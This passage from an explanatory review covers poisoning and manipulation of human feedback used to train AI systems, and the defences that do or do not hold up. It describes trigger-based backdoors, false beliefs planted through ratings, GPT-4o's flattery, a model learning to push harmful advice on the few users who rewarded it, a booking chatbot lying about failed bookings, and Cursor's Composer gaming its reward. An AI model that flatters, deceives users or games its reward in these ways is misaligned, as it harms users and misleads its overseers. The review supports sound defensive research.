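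The researchers did not try the attack on a live product, and they say they could not evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems. Their experiments show that requests and ratings alone can be enough to change which responses a model tends to give. We can't infer from them whether the attack would work on ChatGPT or Claude, or how many ratings it would take.

### Does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

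In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more honest data would overcome an attacker's influence. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, called the trigger. In this case, the models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

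The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number needed stayed about the same while the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the harmless data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

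The results for false financial news support the same conclusion. Hillel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect with 100 poisoned examples. Even when poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the false claim because it is mostly about other things.

Likewise, in the animal-guessing game, honest answers about dogs don't correct the axolotl's row. If language models behave the same way, honest feedback would protect popular subjects much better than obscure ones. Many people ask a public chatbot about the stock market and might give a false headline a thumbs-down, but only the attacker asks about wags. The same pattern would also explain the trigger experiments, since no honest document contained the trigger.

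Trolls supplied half the data in SafetyMix, but the work of Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker with a narrow aim might need far less. Their figure of 250 poisoned texts can't be applied directly to thumbs-up, because their attacker wrote the texts, while a chatbot user has to get the model to write them. They also studied only simple backdoors, and planting a false belief that appears in ordinary conversation may take more examples.

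Later training can also undo some of the damage. In one experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as the researchers continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning that companies do before release.

### Sincere ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it far too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI has not blamed pranksters or saboteurs for the change.

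The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Giving users' ratings more weight could make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 with users, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8, even though the individual scores are the same.

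The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The same update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI published no comparison between the released model and one trained without the ratings. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

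Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because its measures included thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up will tend to do well on those.

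The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. Filtering out dishonest users would not have prevented the episode if the people who gave flattering answers a thumbs up sincerely liked them.

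### Learning to manipulate the few who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models on feedback from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some gave it good ratings when it supported their wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

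When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful wishes, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It gave them such replies and gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not require such an obvious clue.

As with the wags, the overall share of bad feedback hardly mattered. The other 98% of users taught the model how to treat people like themselves, but little about how to treat the 2%. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that no attacker planted and that a certain kind of person triggers. Learning separately from each user, as Cobot did, would not help, because the person who rewards the bad advice also receives it. The researchers expect separate models to make the problem worse.

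Adding conversations from existing safety datasets did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In another, a chatbot that booked travel had learned to claim success when a booking failed, which users could not see. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking.

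Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harm. When 2% of therapy users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Safety training improved some models' scores without making their advice much safer. Examining highly rated conversations would be a better check, though the second language model missed much of the subtler manipulation.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, most of them by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but it does not estimate how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

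Cursor saw a milder form of the problem in a real product. Composer sometimes has to call other software, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem when its monitoring showed a fall in the number of edits. Jackson and colleagues report that the company began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

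### Thanking a model for a failure

Polite users can mislead a system as badly as trolls. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models practise shopping in a simulated online store and retrained them every night on the day's apparent successes. A separate model judged success by reading the simulated customer's reaction. The shopping model with 600 million parameters scored 13 out of 100 before training and about 62 when it learned only from purchases that really matched the request.

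One version of the judge counted thanks as approval. When a customer who wanted loafers got nothing but thanked the model warmly for trying, the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five models stopped buying things after the first night, when each had learned from one to three such failures, and their scores dropped to 3 or below as a result.

A better judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 those four models' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their training data had stayed clean. The fifth model had collapsed after learning from a single polite failure.

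Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (a rank correlation of −0.81). Souly and colleagues found that the share of bad examples hardly mattered. The results probably differ because every shopping lesson was about the same skill, so a good lesson directly countered a bad one, while Souly and colleagues' clean text never mentioned the trigger.

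In a second set of experiments, Kongsilp used a customer-service test in which the simulated customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customers had thanked the model. Reading the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers did not know that anything had gone wrong.

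## Which defences worked, and under what conditions

Every defence in the nine cases depends on some fact about the contributors or the operator, and it tends to fail where that fact no longer holds. The cases compare as follows:

| Case | What contributors supplied | Motive of the bad ones | Documented damage | Main defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP Game and reCAPTCHA | Picture labels, transcribed words | Points, amusement, rigging a poll | Some nonsense labels in Google's version; no known false transcriptions | Agreement between strangers | Attacks observed |
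| Open Mind Common Sense | Sentences and votes | Amusement, points, sincere prejudice | Gibberish and slurs in the database; prejudice in later models | Repetition and voting | Bad entries observed, motives unknown |
| OpenStreetMap and Pokémon GO | Map edits | Advantage in a game | 2,058 known batches of false edits | Volunteers' repairs, then infrequent copying | Attacks observed |
| Cobot | Rewards and punishments | Enthusiasm | One user's taste affected the whole room | Separate learning for each user | Heavy use observed, attack only feared |
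| Restaurant Game and LIGHT | Acted scenes and conversation | Amusement | Absurd recordings, some of which automated characters copied | Filters for unlikely behaviour, fixed replies | Pranks observed |
| Tay | Tweets | Amusement, malice | Offensive posts; no proof of lasting change in the model | Topic filters, which failed | Attack observed, learning unproven |
| BlenderBot 3 | Messages and ratings | Provocation | Many hostile chats; no known harm to the retrained model | Paid ratings and troll filters | Trolls observed, false labels simulated |
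| Chatbot Arena | Votes | Promoting a model | None known from false votes | Hidden names, vote limits, checks for odd voting | Attacks simulated |
| Models trained on thumbs ratings | Ratings and conversations | Sabotage in experiments, sincere liking in GPT-4o | Flattery in a real product; false facts in small test models | Tests before release | Sabotage simulated, flattery observed |

None of these operators seems to have turned a defence on for some live users and off for others, which would have been the best test. The evidence for most defences therefore comes from simulations, counts of the bad input that was caught, or the operator's own account.

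### Independence, test questions and time

An agreement rule depends on people reaching the same answer independently. reCAPTCHA nearly ensured this, because attackers could not choose which scanned word they received. In Google Image Labeler, players could see their partners' guesses, so nonsense words spread. Operators can hide earlier answers and assign items at random. Neither measure helps when honest people make the same mistake, as they did with "cytoplasm" in Project Discovery.

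Known-answer tests work only if the operator has correct answers and contributors can't recognise the tests. Meta had reliable answers for BlenderBot 3x because it paid people other than the users to judge replies. reCAPTCHA also had reliable answers, but some attackers learned to spot the control word. A test also covers only its own subject, so questions about cats would miss the farmer who lies only about wolves.

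Screening takes time, and someone has to use that time well. Volunteers had months to remove false parks before Niantic next copied the map, whereas Tay's tweets went out without any such delay. OpenAI had time before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it did not test for flattery.

### Fifty trolls among a thousand users

Bans, caps and per-user filters depend on the operator being able to recognise returning users. LambdaMOO's regulars used lasting characters, which let Cobot keep one user's fondness for roll calls from affecting what it learned about others. Blocked OpenStreetMap users could open new accounts, so moderators could not recognise them.

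Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are trolls. Each ordinary user posts one example and each troll posts ten. The trolls are 5% of the users but supply 500 of the 1,450 examples, or 34%. If the operator gives every account the same total weight, a troll's ten examples count as one and the trolls' share falls to 5%. They can recover the lost influence by opening nine more accounts each:

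| Arrangement | Trolls' weight | Everyone else's weight | Trolls' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example counts equally | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Every account counts equally | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The same, with 10 accounts per troll | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| The same, with 20 accounts per troll | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |

If trolls are a fraction *t* of the people and each has *m* times an ordinary person's weight, their share of the total weight is *mt*/(*mt* + 1 − *t*). A cap per account sets *m* to 1, but only if each person has one account.

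A cap also reduces the influence of the most active honest people. On OpenStreetMap, 174 accounts repaired false edits made by 815 accounts. If every account had had equal influence, the vandals would have outweighed the people repairing their edits by almost five to one.

Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, limited each contributor's effect on the result instead of the number of examples. They used a support vector machine, a program that draws a boundary between two kinds of item. After training on *m* examples, it has given each one a weight between 0 and 1/*m*, which measures how much the boundary depends on that example. Examples on the wrong side get the full weight. If the boundary is roughly right, most of a liar's examples will be on the wrong side, so their average weight will be unusually high. For a teacher who supplied *n* examples, the method requires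 that

average weight of the teacher's examples ≤ average weight of all examples + ε/(*m*√*n*)

Here ε sets how far above average a teacher may go. The researchers divided news articles at random among 100 simulated teachers and had 5 to 40 of them reverse every label. With 40 teachers reversing labels, on three of the six tasks the false labels did about a fifth as much damage to the defended model as to an ordinary support vector machine.

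Their analysis assumes that most of the data comes from good teachers and that examples reach teachers at random. Bad teachers may collude, but they must not know which examples the good ones have. Real contributors choose their own subjects, so the researchers also tested a variant of the method with each teacher limited to a single topic. The variant's advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false.

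An attacker with fake accounts can get around this cap too. With ε set to 1, as in the experiments, an account with a single example has an allowance of 1/*m*. No example can weigh more than that, so the cap never restrains such an account. Dekel and Shamir mention people who pose as many users to click on their own search results, and these people could exploit this weakness.

### Why voting fails at one half

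Most filters learn what is normal from the contributors themselves, so they work only when most contributors are honest. Most contributors to Open Mind Common Sense were honest, and its voters rejected gibberish. Most players of The Restaurant Game were honest too, except during raids from 4chan.

Suppose honest voters are always right, liars all choose the same wrong answer, and the system picks voters at random. The majority then goes wrong this often:

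| Share of voters who lie together | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

Below one half, collecting more votes corrects the errors. Above it, more votes make the false answer more certain.

No calculation that uses only the votes can remove this barrier. Suppose half the raters rate a set of replies honestly, while the other half copy those ratings but assign them to the replies in one shuffled order. Both halves are equally consistent, and nothing in the ratings shows which is honest.

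*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) gives a method that works even when most of the data is dishonest. It produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because, if a fifth of the data is honest, for example, at most five separate groups can be that large. The operator then chooses from the list using a few carefully checked examples, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

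The method works because false data can move the answer only slightly if it resembles the honest data. The program can separate false data into its own group if it is different enough to move the answer a long way. When the task is to estimate an average and a fraction α of the data is honest, the best answer on the list has an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. With 25% honest data, that is about twice the spread, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

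These guarantees assume that the honest examples are independent samples from one source with limited spread, and that the checked examples come from the same source. They also require a convex measure of error, roughly one with a single valley, which neural networks generally do not have. Because the guarantees apply to overall error, they offer little protection against a narrow falsehood such as the invented wag.

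Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, had already applied the idea to crowd workers who rate one another's work. The honest raters should form one large group with similar opinions. A manager rates a few items, finds the large group whose ratings agree with the manager's, and uses that group's ratings to select the best items. This works even if most raters are dishonest, however closely they coordinate.

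The honest raters must make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. The manager should also rate last, so that the liars cannot adapt to the manager's choices. The manager's work does not grow with the number of raters.

The guarantee requires many ratings, though. It needs on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) from each rater and 1/(βε²) from the manager, where α is the honest share of raters, β the share of items to select and ε the acceptable loss of quality. If half the raters are honest and β and ε are both 10%, that means 800,000 ratings from each rater and 1,000 from the manager, before constants. The researchers think the number per rater could be lower. As it stands, the theorem proves that recovery is possible but is of little practical use for a real service.

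### Scores for individual contributors

Reputation scores are meant to identify unreliable workers without any trusted answers. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, penalise workers for disagreement on yes-or-no questions. If nine workers answer yes and one answers no, each of the nine gets a penalty of 1/9 and the dissenter gets 1. A worker's score is their average penalty across the disputed questions they answered, and the operator removes the workers with the highest scores.

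The researchers proved that this ranks honest workers correctly when there are no attackers, provided that the work is evenly distributed and many people answer each question. When attackers answer yes to everything and half the true answers are yes, a perfectly accurate worker scores better than the attackers only if the honest share of workers exceeds 1/(1 + μ). μ is the average reliability of honest workers, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). If honest workers are right 90% of the time, μ is 0.8 and they must make up at least 56% of the crowd.

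Colluders who know the honest answers can do damage that no method based only on labels can prevent. In the simplest case, one honest worker answers a set of questions and one attacker gives the opposite answer to each, so the labels alone don't show which of them is honest. The general theorem is that if *k* or fewer honest people answered a set of questions, *k* attackers can make at least half of the set come out wrong in the worst case.

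On real collections of labels, filtering out workers with a second version of the score improved the accuracy of simple majority voting by 2.5% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried removing up to ten workers and reported the best result. In simulations, filtering sometimes made the results worse. Some methods of combining labels can detect a worker who lies consistently and reverse that worker's answers, but they lose this information if a filter has already removed the worker.

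Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the quality of the items and the reliability of the workers together. They take the formula behind Chatbot Arena's ranking and add each worker's reliability, *b*, between −1 and 1. With *r* for an item's quality, it becomes

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

When A is better by 2 points, a reliable worker (*b* = 1) chooses it 88% of the time, a random clicker (*b* = 0) 50% and a determined liar (*b* = −1) 12%. The program alternates between estimating the qualities and estimating the reliabilities until both stop changing.

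Researchers tested whether estimating each worker's reliability protects against spammers, using 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. They added simulated spammers until these made up 44.4% of the workers. Methods that estimated reliability lost little accuracy, while those that treated all workers alike became much less accurate. Without the added spammers, estimating reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, perhaps because the people who collected the judgments had already removed workers who failed test questions.

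These methods all need enough judgments from each worker, and this data had about 61 per worker. Anyone using them also needs a reason to believe that most workers are honest, because the formula gives the same probabilities if every *r* and every *b* changes sign. The judgments therefore fit a crowd of honest workers with a few liars exactly as well as a crowd of liars with a few honest workers.

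### Preferences that are false on purpose

People who rate chatbots may have sincere preferences and still gain by misreporting them. Suppose reply A scores 0.5 for humour and 0.5 for accuracy, while reply B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for accuracy. One rater cares only about humour and another only about accuracy. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour, A's total falls to 0.5 and B, the reply she prefers, wins.

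*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that existing methods reward this behaviour. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But with *k* raters, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the highest possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

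Their compromise takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. If five people give humour weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the last one claims 100 instead, the average rises from 0.3 to 20.2 but the median stays at 0.3. This removes most of the incentive to lie if satisfaction depends linearly on the features, the system can adjust each feature separately, and every rater has judged enough varied examples, which someone who clicks thumbs-up twice a month has not.

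*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defence that needs no information about who rated each pair of replies. The operator supplies an upper limit, *K*, on how many preferences an attacker may have reversed. Before training, the method removes the *K* pairs whose reversal would affect the model most, which are those whose replies differ most in the features the model uses. The selection ignores which reply the rater preferred, so an attacker cannot influence it by reversing preferences. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

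The guarantees hold for a simple class of models and assume that training never moves the models too far from their starting point. The guarantees are useful only if the operator's guess at *K* is reasonable. If *K* is too low, the attacker can make more reversals than the method allows for. If there is no attack, the operator has discarded some of the most informative comparisons without any benefit.

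Other recent methods estimate how far to trust each comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 (the label is the opposite of the truth) to 1 (the label is true). With so many adjustable weights, the method could fit almost any data, so it has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each rater's reliability from cases where several people judged the same pair. Companies can have several paid raters judge the same pair, but normally only one person reads a reply in a private chat.

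*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives an upper limit on the total loss of a system that learns continuously. Over *T* rounds with at most *C* reversed labels, the limit has one part that grows with √*T*, for the ordinary loss from learning, and another that grows with *C*, for the harm an attacker adds. A hundred reversed labels therefore add the same amount to the limit whether the system runs for 10,000 rounds or a million. The result assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features and that the system already knows how its actions change the situation, neither of which is true of a chatbot talking to the public.

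### Whom the defences drive away

Filters that flag disagreement also flag people who sincerely disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two sets of answers in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were harmful, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers gave opinions about their working conditions, and 40 were spammers.

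For the conversations, two of the filters helped slightly when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people. For the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers generally moved away from those of the genuine participants.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the crowd quite often, so a filter based on agreement may keep him and remove a thoughtful person with a minority view. The researchers found only two suitable collections, and their lists of spammers may contain mistakes. Still, the result is a good reason to remove few people based on their answers alone and to judge the rest by other evidence, such as time spent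 or test questions.

Requiring accounts can reduce vandalism, since by some estimates unregistered editors commit as much as 97% of it on Wikipedia, but it also keeps out good edits. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) compared activity just before and just after 136 wikis suddenly stopped accepting edits from people who had not logged in. Low-quality edits fell sharply, but the large majority of the lost edits were of higher quality.

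People who already had accounts also contributed less, although nothing had changed for them. Hill and Shaw suggest that newcomers' edits, even poor ones, had given regulars something to improve. Because so many sites changed suddenly, this is fairly strong evidence about the immediate effect on wikis. A chatbot might lose fewer people by requiring a login, since people use it for their own benefit. But rating a reply mostly benefits the company, and many honest users would probably stop if they had to prove who they were first.

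Stronger identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they also tie a person's name or phone number to everything they have submitted. On OpenStreetMap that record would show parks and footpaths, while with a chatbot it could include illnesses, debts and family quarrels. An operator could give each user a random code and store it apart from their name, so that a filter could link one person's ratings without revealing their identity to a reviewer. But long conversations often reveal who the writer is, and random codes would not stop anyone from opening more throwaway accounts.
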